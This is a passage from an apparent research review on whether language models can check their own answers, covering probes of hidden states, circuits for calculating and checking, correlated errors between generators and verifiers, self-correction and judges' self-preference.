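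The probes worked for six models. On the kind of problem they had learned from, their AUROCs were mostly above 0.7, and the best was above 0.9. These are the results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on three sets of mathematics problems and one set of logic problems:

| Probe trained on | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH) | Harder competition maths (AIME) | Logic (KnowLogic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
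| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Probes trained on mathematics did poorly on logic problems, but even the probe trained on logic reached only 0.67 on them, so most of the weakness comes from the problems themselves. Probes trained on logic transferred to mathematics fairly well, which suggests that some of the signal is common to both. Their probabilities did not carry over, however. On AIME, the logic probe's confidence differed from the actual share of right answers by 31 points on average, so a rule such as "stop at 85% confidence" would mean something different there.

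Zhang and colleagues tried such a rule on MATH with the same model. Stopping at the first answer with a probe score above 0.85 saved about 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% with no change in accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave an accuracy of about 82.5%, compared with 87.4% for a probe rule that used a similar number of tokens. They conclude that reasoning models encode whether their answers are correct but fail to use this information.

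The first half of this claim is open to the same objection as *Inside-Out*, that the probe learned from labels. The experiment doesn't establish the second half. The saving shows that this model often continues after a probe could have stopped it, but the signal might still affect which answer the model keeps or when it starts again. The model also learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's long solutions, so it may write extra checks even when its confidence is high.

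Nwadike and colleagues make the related criticism that Zhang and colleagues never changed the signal to see what would happen. Zhang and colleagues also read the signal only from the last layer, after nearly all the computation that could have used it.

The behaviour of larger models suggests that they use something like it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish. Reconsideration, backtracking or sudden realisations appeared in 2.0% of the steps in those responses, compared with 4.5% in the others. If the model ignored the signal completely, the two rates should be similar.

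Easy questions lead both to early confidence and to fewer doubts, so difficulty could produce this link even if the model doesn't use the signal. It would be more convincing if shifts in the signal and reconsidering happened close together, but Boppana and colleagues found no consistent pattern of this kind. In DeepSeek-R1, reconsidering was twice as common soon after a shift in the probe's prediction on one set of questions, but not on a harder set. In another model, the reconsidering tended to appear in the text before the probe's prediction shifted. Their probe also predicted the model's eventual answer, right or wrong, so it measured how committed the model was to an answer more than whether the answer was correct.

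Such signals have been hard to turn into reliable stopping rules. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods on five newer models. Two of the methods used a trained predictor that reads the hidden states. One of these, Thought Calibration, works in a similar way to Zhang and colleagues' probe, which was not among the ten. The table gives average accuracy in mathematics and science.

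| Model | Full reasoning | Thought Calibration | TERMINATOR | Best length, chosen with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 59% | 49% | 30% | 70% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82% | 66% | 45% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 80% | 31% | 57% | 87% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82% | 52% | 63% | 89% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 75% | 55% | 29% | 86% |

Nguyen and colleagues trained both predictors on competition mathematics, so poor transfer to other problems may explain part of the loss.

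The last column shows what a perfect verifier could add by choosing, for each question, the shortest of several reasoning lengths that gives a right answer. Some of the gain is luck, because the model gets several chances and only has to be right once. But when Nguyen and colleagues stopped the reasoning at random points and sampled eight answers at each, accuracy sometimes fell as the reasoning got longer, by more than chance would explain. In those cases the model had a right answer and abandoned it as it kept reasoning, so whatever signal of correctness it had was either wrong at that moment or too weak to prevent this.

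## Circuits for calculating and circuits for checking

Probes can detect signs of correctness while a model reasons, but they don't show which components produce its verdicts. Two studies from 2025 looked for those components, one in models that judge worked sums and the other in a model that solves number puzzles. In both, the verdicts depended on a few attention heads that relate one number in the text to another.

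### Sums that models can do but not check

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) asked four small models whether worked solutions to word problems were valid. Each problem added two single-digit numbers, with a total between 10 and 19. The solution stated the total twice, in an equation and in the final answer, so the researchers could put an error in either or both. A model got credit only if it rejected the faulty solution and accepted a correct version, so random guessing would score 25%.

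| Model | "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." | "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." | "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 61% | 59% | 12% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99% | 99% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88% | 86% | 12% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 90% | 89% | 41% |

Yet all four models always gave the right total when they had to complete the equation themselves. Qwen-2.5-Math, a version trained for mathematics, was the best at catching errors that made the two totals differ and the worst at catching errors that left them the same. A model that only checks whether the two totals match would behave like this.

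To find the components responsible, Bertolazzi and colleagues used *edge attribution patching*, a fast approximation of activation patching that works on the connections between components:

1. Run the model on a faulty solution and on its correct version.
2. For each connection, multiply the difference in its activity between the two runs by the sensitivity of the verdict to that activity. The product estimates how much the verdict would change if the activity from one run replaced the activity from the other.
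3. Add connections to the circuit, starting with the largest estimates, until the circuit reproduces 99% to 101% of the model's preference for the right verdict.

The estimate assumes that the verdict changes in proportion to the activity. This is only roughly true, so the method can miss connections that matter.

The circuits had 100 to 900 connections each, less than 0.1% of the total. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, 53 connections appeared in the circuit for final-answer errors under all eight sentence templates, and 49 of them also belonged to the circuit for equation errors. Most were in the middle layers, at the position of the final answer.

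Some of the attention heads in these circuits compare digits. Bertolazzi and colleagues call them *consistency heads*. In one head in layer 12, attention between a digit of the final answer and the corresponding digit of the equation is high when they match. If the equation has 16 and the answer has 13, attention is high between the two 1s and low between the 6 and the 3. If both have 16, attention is high for both digits, as it is for a correct solution.

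The researchers drew two predictions from this finding. Models should miss an error that appears in both places, and changing a few consistency heads should change the verdict. The last column of the table confirms the first prediction. To test the second, they ran each model on solutions with the repeated error, but gave two to six heads the attention pattern from a solution with the error only in the equation. All four models then caught many more of the repeated errors. However, they also multiplied the pattern by 3.1 to 3.4, so the heads can control the verdict when their signal is unusually strong but may have less control in normal operation.

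### Where the sum appears

Bertolazzi and colleagues then looked for the circuit that calculates. They cut the prompts off after "5 + 8 =" and compared them with prompts containing other numbers, such as "3 + 9 =". In all four models, the circuit's connections were mostly in the higher layers. Probes could also read the correct total only from the higher layers, except in Phi-3-Mini, where they had some success in the middle layers too. Phi-3-Mini also caught more of the repeated errors than the other models did. This fits the idea that computing the sum earlier helps with checking, but one model can't establish it. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found a similar delay in Qwen3-4B, where the digits of a sum are almost unreadable through the early and middle layers and emerge at around layer 24.

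Within a single forward pass, information can only move from lower layers to higher ones. A comparison in the middle layers therefore can't use a sum that the model computes in a higher layer, even if it computes that sum at an earlier position in the text.

The researchers tested this explanation by moving the sum from a late layer to an early one. After reading "5 + 8 = 1", the model is predicting the next digit, so its late layers should contain the 3 of 13. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, they added the layer-22 hidden state from this position to the layer-1 state at the next position, where the text has a 6. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by around 81 points, while accuracy on errors in the equation alone fell only a little. A similar step clearly helped Qwen-2.5-Math and Phi-3-Mini, but helped Llama-3.2-3B less.

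So the parts of the model that check can evidently use the correct sum if they receive it early enough. A better test would add the state from a different sum, which should make the model reject a correct solution. If it did, the benefit would have to come from the digit in the added state, not from the disturbance of adding it.

The result fits the idea of two readouts from the same hidden states at least as well as it fits separate machinery. The verdict draws on the model's single stream of hidden states before the sum appears there, and the answer draws on it afterwards. This also suggests that writing out a calculation could help because a written "13" enters the next run at the bottom layer, early enough for the middle layers to use.

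Information that becomes available only in later layers also lowers accuracy in tasks that don't involve checking. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer the same kinds of question about images and text, such as how many bananas there are. The models did worse with images, and their hidden states for an image resembled those for the matching text only in the later layers. Copying these later states back into earlier layers closed a third of the accuracy gap on average. The delay that Bertolazzi and colleagues found may therefore be a general limitation of running through the layers once.

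### A puzzle with the answer in the prompt

When the prompt gives the correct result, a model can check its arithmetic just by comparing numbers, which is otherwise a poor check. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Andrew Lee and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights to combine three or four numbers to reach a target given in the prompt. For example, given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, it can answer 40 × 14 / 20.

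Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and a fixed format, and the model's output became very regular. It lists attempts such as "40 + 14 − 20", marks each failure "(not 28)" and marks the solution "(this works)". The researchers therefore knew exactly where each verdict would appear, and they traced the mechanism from both ends.

Lee and colleagues worked backwards from the output, starting with the MLP blocks, which transform information at a single position. Each block contains thousands of units, and each unit adds a fixed direction to the hidden state when it is active. Using a probe for correct attempts, they found units in the later layers that make words such as "success" or "correct" more likely, and others that promote words such as "failed". When they switched off 50 success units in each layer of the second half, the model became less certain, but its most likely verdict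 was still "this works". Switching off the failure units as well had more effect, because inactive units in this model have slightly negative activity. An inactive "failed" unit therefore pushes the model slightly towards "success", and switching it off removes that push.

The researchers looked for attention heads that attend to the target in the prompt. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 gave the target at least 10% of their attention when an attempt was right. All but one were in the first 22 of the 36 layers. When the researchers switched these heads off, the model failed to recognise its correct solution in nearly all of 300 test puzzles and kept trying other combinations.

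To narrow this down, the researchers scored each of the 33 heads by how strongly its weights would activate the success units, then switched off heads in order of score. Switching off three heads in layer 17 was enough to disable the check, and the activity of most success units fell to about zero or below. The mechanism therefore seems to begin with heads that attend to the target and activate units that make the model write "this works".

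Similar heads already existed before the reinforcement learning. Given five worked examples, the original Qwen model solved puzzles in the same format. Switching off its look-back heads made it reject correct solutions, at least at first. Switching off only the three heads from the trained model had less effect. Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads.

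In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a larger and more general reasoning model, the smallest reported set had 351 of 1,920 heads. Even then, the model usually corrected itself after rejecting a right solution. It would write something like "Wait", go through the calculation and conclude that the solution works. The check is evidently much harder to remove from a general model than from the specialised one, where it depends on three heads.

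### Whether checking has its own components

Neither study shows the double dissociation we would expect if calculating and checking used separate machinery. Lee and colleagues switched off the heads only when the model was about to give a verdict. The heads were working normally while it calculated, so we can't tell whether the model could still find solutions without them. It may well need to attend to the target to choose its next attempt.

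The heads also don't seem to be specialised for checking. Attention heads commonly look back at an earlier occurrence of the same token, and researchers first described this behaviour in heads that help models continue repeated sequences. The puzzle model probably uses a general ability to match tokens, which produces a verdict because a match happens to mean success.

In the study of sums, the search method could not have included the calculation of 5 + 8 in the checking circuit, even if the verdict depended on it. The method estimates a connection's effect as a product that includes the difference in the model's activity between the faulty and correct versions of a solution. Both versions begin with the same "5 + 8 =", so the activity up to that point is identical, and any addition of 5 and 8 at the equals sign scores exactly zero.

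The main evidence that these models don't use their own sums to check is therefore that they fail on repeated errors and that the repair works. Bertolazzi and colleagues also kept only prompts on which the model's verdict was right, and every faulty solution in these prompts gave two different totals, so it is unsurprising that the search found a comparison of totals.

The prompts for calculating and checking also differ in where they end and what output they require. The calculating prompt stops at an equals sign and requires a number, while the checking prompt continues for another sentence and requires a word such as "valid". Either difference could lead to different connections.

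Finally, results from small models may not apply to large ones. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) compared twelve models and found that larger ones were less credulous about proposed answers to word problems. Small groups of heads may also matter less in deeper models. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studied errors in which models get a plus or minus sign wrong, and found no single attention head responsible. In one Qwen model, switching off all the attention in layer 77 corrected none of 191 such errors. The models made these errors while producing answers, so the results aren't direct evidence about checking, but they show that a mathematical failure need not depend on a few heads.

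### How much circuits differ anyway

Even if the circuits for calculating and checking have little in common, this would mean something only if circuits for the same purpose have much more in common. Neither study measured how much circuits differ between any two prompts of different form. Later research gives some idea, and most of it suggests that circuits differ a great deal even when the purpose stays the same. The usual measure is

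overlap = (parts that belong to both circuits) ÷ (parts that belong to at least one).

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, come closest to the missing baseline. They gave 13 models the same sums in digits and in words, as in "44 + 22" and "forty-four plus twenty-two", and identified the 1% of MLP units that mattered most in each case. The average overlap was 0.145 between digits and English words, and only 0.069 between digits and Italian words. Two random sets of that size would have an overlap of about 0.005, so the circuits are clearly related, but most of their units differ.

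Some of the low overlap may come from models that failed to calculate at all with words, rather than from the change in form itself. Median accuracy fell from 87% with digits to 36% in English and 7% in Italian, and models with more overlap between digits and English were more accurate in English.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found more support for the idea that circuits depend on purpose. They used easier expressions, such as "2 * 1 + 3", and changed either the form of the expression or the instruction. The circuits for calculating with digits and with words were relatively similar, while the circuits for calculating an expression and for spelling it out in words were not. If the same is true of checking, it would be harder to attribute the different circuits for sums and verdicts to wording. But calculating an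 expression and spelling it out also require different output, so purpose and form still changed together to some extent.

Kisako and colleagues warn that circuits with little overlap need not be independent, because a few shared connections may contribute heavily to several tasks. Results from Nikankin and colleagues also suggest that different components can do the same job. Their circuits for images and text had only 18% of their components in common on average. Yet the parts that processed the question could be swapped between the two circuits with little loss in performance, as could the parts that produced the answer. Only the parts that processed the image or text itself were not interchangeable.

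A model can even have several circuits for the same prompts. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied GPT-2 on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right continuation is "Mary". After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, and each gave the right answer every time. Removing either one reduced accuracy to about 46%, roughly the level of guessing between the two names, so neither was just a backup. This may be why other ways of scoring heads gave Lee and colleagues different small sets that also disabled the check.

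The opposite problem is that one circuit can contain two mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, searched for a circuit using a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. The circuit reproduced 92% of Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour on the addition problems and 70% on the box questions. A circuit found from addition problems alone failed completely on the box questions. A circuit that accounts for a model's verdicts could likewise combine two ways of checking, such as comparing totals and redoing the sum.

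Rai and colleagues also compared 136 pairs of circuits for variants of the same task, such as sentences with two people or three. Both circuits worked on the other's variant in only 43 pairs, just one did in 86, and neither did in seven. The overlap between two circuits barely predicted whether they would transfer in this way, with a median of 0.54 for pairs where both did and 0.45 for pairs where neither did. Arithmetic circuits transferred more consistently. Both transferred in three of the five arithmetic pairs, and one did in each of the other two.

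Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether circuits are specific to their tasks. They found circuits of attention heads and whole MLP blocks for six tasks in five models, then switched them off. Switching off a task's own circuit reduced accuracy more than switching off another task's circuit, by only 0.7 points with one search method and by 5.4 points with another. The two methods gave quite different circuits for the same task.

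These are some of the overlaps that researchers have measured:

| What the two circuits are for | Parts compared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks, same search method (Li and Subramani) | Heads and MLP blocks | 0.56 |
| Variants of one task, where each circuit works for the other (Rai and colleagues) | Connections | 0.54 |
| The same task, different search methods (Li and Subramani) | Heads and MLP blocks | 0.23 |
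| Checking for an error in the equation or in the final answer, Qwen-2.5-1.5B (Bertolazzi and colleagues) | Connections | 0.20 |
| The same kinds of question about images and text (Nikankin and colleagues) | Heads and MLP units | 0.18 |
| The same sums in digits and English words (de Varda and colleagues) | MLP units | 0.145 |
| The same task, with a penalty for reusing connections (Chen and colleagues) | Connections | 0.04 |

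The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers used different parts, models and methods. Circuit size also affects the overlap. The two circuits for checking sums have an overlap of only 0.20, largely because one has 245 connections and the other has 53, nearly all of which also belong to the larger circuit. Still, the highest overlap in the table is between circuits for different tasks, and the lowest is between two circuits for the same task. A low overlap between calculating and checking would therefore prove very little on its own.

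Circuits are more specific to a task when researchers study individual MLP units instead of whole blocks. In Li and Subramani's experiments, switching off a task's own units did 27 to 29 points more damage than switching off another task's units. But the circuits varied widely between examples of the same task, and the units that recurred across examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit.

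Addition was an exception even at the coarser level. Switching off the heads and blocks that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks. So models may well have components specific to calculating. None of the six tasks involved checking a given answer, so the experiment can't show whether checking depends on those components too.

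### Whether circuits explain mistakes

A circuit that accounts for a model's right verdicts may not account for its wrong ones, which Bertolazzi and colleagues most wanted to explain. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested several circuits for the task with Mary and John in GPT-2. In one standard test, the circuits matched 97% to over 99% of the model's correct choices but only 11% to 42% of its errors. So for most errors, the circuit gave the right answer when the full model gave the wrong one.

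Extending a circuit can sometimes recover the missing influences. When Zhang and colleagues added heads at 63 positions to one circuit, the share of errors it reproduced rose from 14% to 75%, with almost no loss on correct choices. On another task, completing a program's documentation, one circuit matched errors slightly more often than correct choices, so how well a circuit explains errors has to be tested in each case.

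*The Validation Gap* does better here than most circuit studies. The researchers predicted from the consistency heads that the models would miss a particular kind of error, then found that they did. A general claim that models have a generator and a verifier would not have predicted which errors they would miss. But the researchers tested their explanation by changing heads and hidden states, and did not report whether the circuit alone would accept the same faulty solutions as the full model.

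### A comparison that could settle more

To separate purpose from form, researchers could cross the two, using the same sum throughout:

| | The output is a number | The output is "yes" or "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating | 5 + 8 = | Is the sum of 5 and 8 odd? |
| Checking | 5 + 8 = 16. How many digits of the total are wrong? | Is it true that 5 + 8 = 16? |

Bertolazzi and colleagues in effect compared the top-left and bottom-right cells of this table, which differ in both purpose and form. Researchers could use all four prompts to test whether circuits are more alike when they share a purpose or when they share an output. Each prompt should also have a counterpart with one of the added numbers changed, so that the calculation can show up in every circuit.

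If calculating and checking use separate machinery, the two checking circuits should resemble each other more than either resembles the calculating circuit with the same kind of output. Switching off the parts found only in the checking circuits should also harm performance on both checking prompts and neither calculating prompt, and the reverse should hold for parts found only in the calculating circuits. If the circuits instead group by output, the differences found so far probably reflect how a model produces a number or a "yes" more than whether it is calculating or checking.

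## Checking one's own answer and checking another model's

If a model's verifier works independently of its generator, it should catch the model's own errors as well as it catches equally difficult errors from other models. Researchers can test this from behaviour alone.

A verifier is much more useful when its errors are independent of the generator's. Suppose a generator is right 70% of the time and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 63 of the 70 right ones. If it also accepts 20% of the 30 wrong ones, or 6, then 63 of the 69 accepted answers are right, or 91%. If it shares the generator's errors and accepts 70% of the wrong ones, or 21, then only 63 of the 84 accepted answers are right, or 75%, which is not much better than the 70% without a verifier.

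### A judge with nearly the same evidence

Psychologists have a mathematical model of this problem. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, treat a person who rates their own decision as two parties, an actor and a judge. The true state of the world, d, is either +1 or −1, for example because dots on a screen are moving right or left. Each party receives its own noisy evidence:

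actor's evidence = d + noise, and judge's evidence = d + noise,

where ρ is the correlation between the two noises. The actor answers "right" if its evidence is above zero and "left" otherwise. The judge then estimates the probability that the answer is correct, using its own evidence and the answer itself.

Fleming and Daw call this a *second-order* model. In a *first-order* model, the actor and the judge use the same evidence. When there are two options, the judge's confidence in the chosen one can never fall below 50%, because the actor would have chosen the other if the evidence had favoured it. Such a judge can tell easy decisions from hard ones but can never conclude that the actor made a mistake.

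The effect of the correlation is easy to calculate for a simpler judge that rejects an answer whenever its own evidence favors the other answer. If both noises have a standard deviation of 1, the actor and the judge are each right 84% of the time.

| Correlation (ρ) | Errors caught | Right answers rejected | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 11% | 92% |
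| 0.9 | 27% | 5% | 87% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 84% |

The judge's verdicts are right 84% of the time in every row, so we can't tell how useful a verifier is from the accuracy of its verdicts.

The second-order model also made the surprising prediction that people judge their decisions better after acting than before, because the action gives a clue to evidence that isn't otherwise available for the judgment. After running their simulations, Fleming and Daw found a published anagram experiment whose results fitted this prediction. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* later found the same improvement in two more experiments.

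However, the model does not specify the mechanism that supplies the judge's evidence. Fleming and Daw point out that this evidence could come from a parallel pathway, from the same activity at a later moment, or from a noisy readout of the actor's evidence. So a language model could catch some of its own errors without having a separate verifier. Shared errors also do not prove a shared mechanism, since even unrelated models, such as GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, make some of the same mistakes.

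### From knowing to correcting

Early findings seemed to conflict. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues argued that models "mostly know what they know", because P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, was a fairly good guide to whether the answer was right. In 2023, Huang and colleagues concluded that models could not yet correct their own reasoning. Guey and Bougault (2026) note in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* that trying to correct reasoning without outside information could even make it worse.

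Both findings can be true of the same model. A first-order judge's confidence is useful because it is lower on hard questions, but it never gives a reason to change an answer.

Reasoning models seemed to solve the problem, since they often write "wait" and go back over their work. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined how much this helps. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, and used another language model to find every point where a response reached a possible answer. They counted everything after the first such point as reflection.

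Over 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found even less benefit in DeepSeek-R1, where checking after the first answer corrected only five failed answers, all by fixing the format.

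The 90% figure makes reflection look worse than it is, because confirming a right answer is not a failure. The share of wrong answers that reflection corrects is more informative. If 70% of first answers were right, for example, a gain of 1.4 to 3.5 points would mean that reflection corrected a net 5% to 12% of the errors, which is still low. But a model may also check individual steps before it reaches its first answer, and Kang and colleagues did not count those checks as reflection.

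They also trained two ordinary models on solutions that stopped after the first possible answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Training on solutions with six answers raised accuracy by about 4 points compared with training on solutions with one. Nearly all of the gain from this extra reflection, 3.75 points, came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from better corrections.

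### The same error in two places

A model may fail to correct an error because it can't recognise it or because it never starts to check. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by putting the same error either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. For example, the user asks for 1 + 1, and "The answer is 3" is already in the model's reply or is included in the user's message. The model then continues from there. The errors range from trivial ones like this to faulty steps in longer solutions.

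Tsui defines the *blind spot* as

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) ÷ (accuracy when it is in the user's message).

A model that reaches the right answer 60% of the time after the user's error but only 21% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, without any training. The effect is large enough to make ordinary models about as accurate as reasoning models, as these results for errors in the model's own reply show:

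| Model | No reasoning | No reasoning, with "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 57% | 90% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 12% | 87% | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5% | 79% | 89% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33% | 86% | 88% |

Each Qwen3 model has the same weights whether reasoning is on or off, so the weights evidently contain the ability to correct these errors, but the model often doesn't use it.

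Tsui traces the failure to training data. In four common datasets for training chat assistants, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two datasets, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Fewer than 2% of the examples were about mathematics, but Tsui measured the improvement on mathematical errors, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correcting itself.

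Tsui averaged the difference in hidden states between the two versions at the last token of the error. This gave a direction for whose turn the error was in. In two models, moving the hidden state towards the user's side made the model correct more of the errors in its own reply. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the hidden state along this direction, so there seem to be at least two ways to trigger a correction.

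The experiment measures a model's tendency to volunteer a correction more than its ability to judge an answer. In the first version, the model can end its turn, while in the second it has to reply to a false statement. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of whose turn it is. Every test case also contains an error, so a model that always tried to correct the previous text would do well if it could work out the right answer, even though this habit might do harm when the previous text was right.

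More importantly, the errors in the main experiment were artificial, even when they appeared in the models' own replies. Tsui also took errors that models had really made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these. Tsui treats this as the minimum share they could have caught, because they might have missed the rest either because they lacked the knowledge or because they failed to use it. Still, moving a real error into the user's message helped much less than moving an artificial one.

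This may also explain why reasoning models do well in one study and poorly in the other. They have almost no blind spot for errors that someone else inserted, but they rarely fix their own wrong final answers. An inserted error usually conflicts with what the model would have written, so solving the problem again exposes it. Solving it again is less likely to expose the model's own error, because the model may repeat it.

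### Checking relatives and strangers

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of verifier: the model that wrote the answer, another model from the same family, and a model from a different family. The study tested 37 open models with up to 72 billion weights on nine tasks, including Sudoku, matrix multiplication, school and competition mathematics, common sense and science. Solvers and verifiers both wrote out their reasoning.

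Like Song and colleagues, they measured how much accuracy rises when they keep only the answers the verifier accepts, which they call the *verifier gain*. In the example at the start of this discussion, the gain is 21 points for the independent verifier and 5 points for the one that shares the generator's errors.

Models gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more when a model from the same family checked them, and most when the checker came from another family. Stronger models gave more accurate verdicts overall, but they were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Reasoning training had a similar effect in two Qwen families. It made the models better at solving problems and more useful as verifiers for other models, but reduced what they gained from checking their own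 answers.

Lu and colleagues propose two explanations. One is that verifiers are biased towards solutions that resemble their own, and they did accept more wrong answers from models whose solutions were more similar to theirs. The other is that strong models have already done much of the checking while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of the older Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's.

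Part of the pattern would appear even without either effect. A model that is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points from any verifier. A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones gives that model a gain of about 4 points, but gives a model that is right 60% of the time a gain of about 27. A strong model's errors are also likely to be on the hardest questions, where any verifier would accept more wrong answers. Showing that a model is especially bad at judging *itself* therefore requires a comparison on the same questions.

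Gains were also larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than for questions that depend on knowledge, where checking an answer takes roughly the same knowledge as producing it. This supports the task asymmetry reading. It also fits the single-strength account of factual answers, which predicts little gain when a model checks its own answers.

Even an unrelated verifier may share the generator's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Some agreement is expected because some wrong options are more plausible than others, but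 a plausible wrong option can mislead the verifier as well as the generator.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a similar pattern when models judged which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Errors were about as correlated between frontier models from different companies as they were between three Gemini models.

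Wrong labels in the benchmark could account for much of this. If 4% of the labels were wrong, and each judge independently made real errors on another 4% of the pairs, the judges would appear about 92% accurate and their errors would correlate at about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that changing some labels at random made little difference, but they tested this on weaker judges, whose many real errors would hide the effect.

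### Does a model prefer its own writing?

Earlier researchers reported that models acting as judges favour their own responses, a tendency called *self-preference*. To avoid counting deserved votes as bias, some of them looked only at cases where the judge's own response was worse than its rival. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) that this isn't enough. A model that got a question wrong is probably also a poor judge of that question, and a judge that guesses will vote for its own worse response half the time.

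Their control keeps the judge and the question the same, but replaces the judge's response with another model's response that also lost to the same rival. Any preference that remains in this comparison can't be self-preference, so they subtract it. These are some of the results for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam:

| Judge | Votes for its own worse response | Excess over votes for another model's worse response |
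|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65% | 23 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54% | 3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62% | 19 points |

Across 16 models and nine datasets, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The remaining self-preference was often larger in bigger models, but these made so few errors that some estimates are based on 20 to 60 questions.

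It is also unclear whether the remaining preference is about authorship. A model's response expresses what the model already believes, so a judge might prefer its own response because it agrees with the content. Żatuchin (2026) provides some evidence for this in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, which reanalysed an experiment where five older models described products, research papers and films, then chose between a human's description and a model's. The models generally preferred text by models, but the extra preference for their own was only 1.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The two descriptions in each pair covered the same item, so there was little difference in belief for the judge to respond to.

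Żatuchin found a much larger preference, about 15 points, in a different experiment where four models answered questions using passages that models had written from memory. He points out that such a passage repeats what the model that wrote it already believes. But with only four models, this result is barely significant, and the models favoured text from closely related models about as strongly as their own.

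Guey and Bougault tested more directly whether authorship matters. They took drafts that broke a simple instruction, such as to write everything in capitals, and offered models an edit that a program had confirmed would fix the problem. Models rejected 15% of the fixes to their own drafts, while other models rejected 20% of the same fixes. The difference could be due to chance, and the sample of 85 drafts was too small to rule out effects below about 13 percentage points. But the result gives no sign that models are more likely to reject a specific correction when the draft is their own.

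### An excess for the model's own errors

The most direct test of the independent verifier is *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which gave six models questions about medical images, such as where an abnormality is, and then asked each model in a new conversation whether its answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers.

The models might simply be lenient with every model's answers, so the researchers had all six judge the wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written them. The analysis of the 122,364 judgments allowed for differences in how lenient each verifier was, how convincing each generator's errors were and how difficult each question was. All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high as for another model's. A verifier that would accept a wrong answer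 half the time from another model would accept it 70% to 90% of the time from itself.

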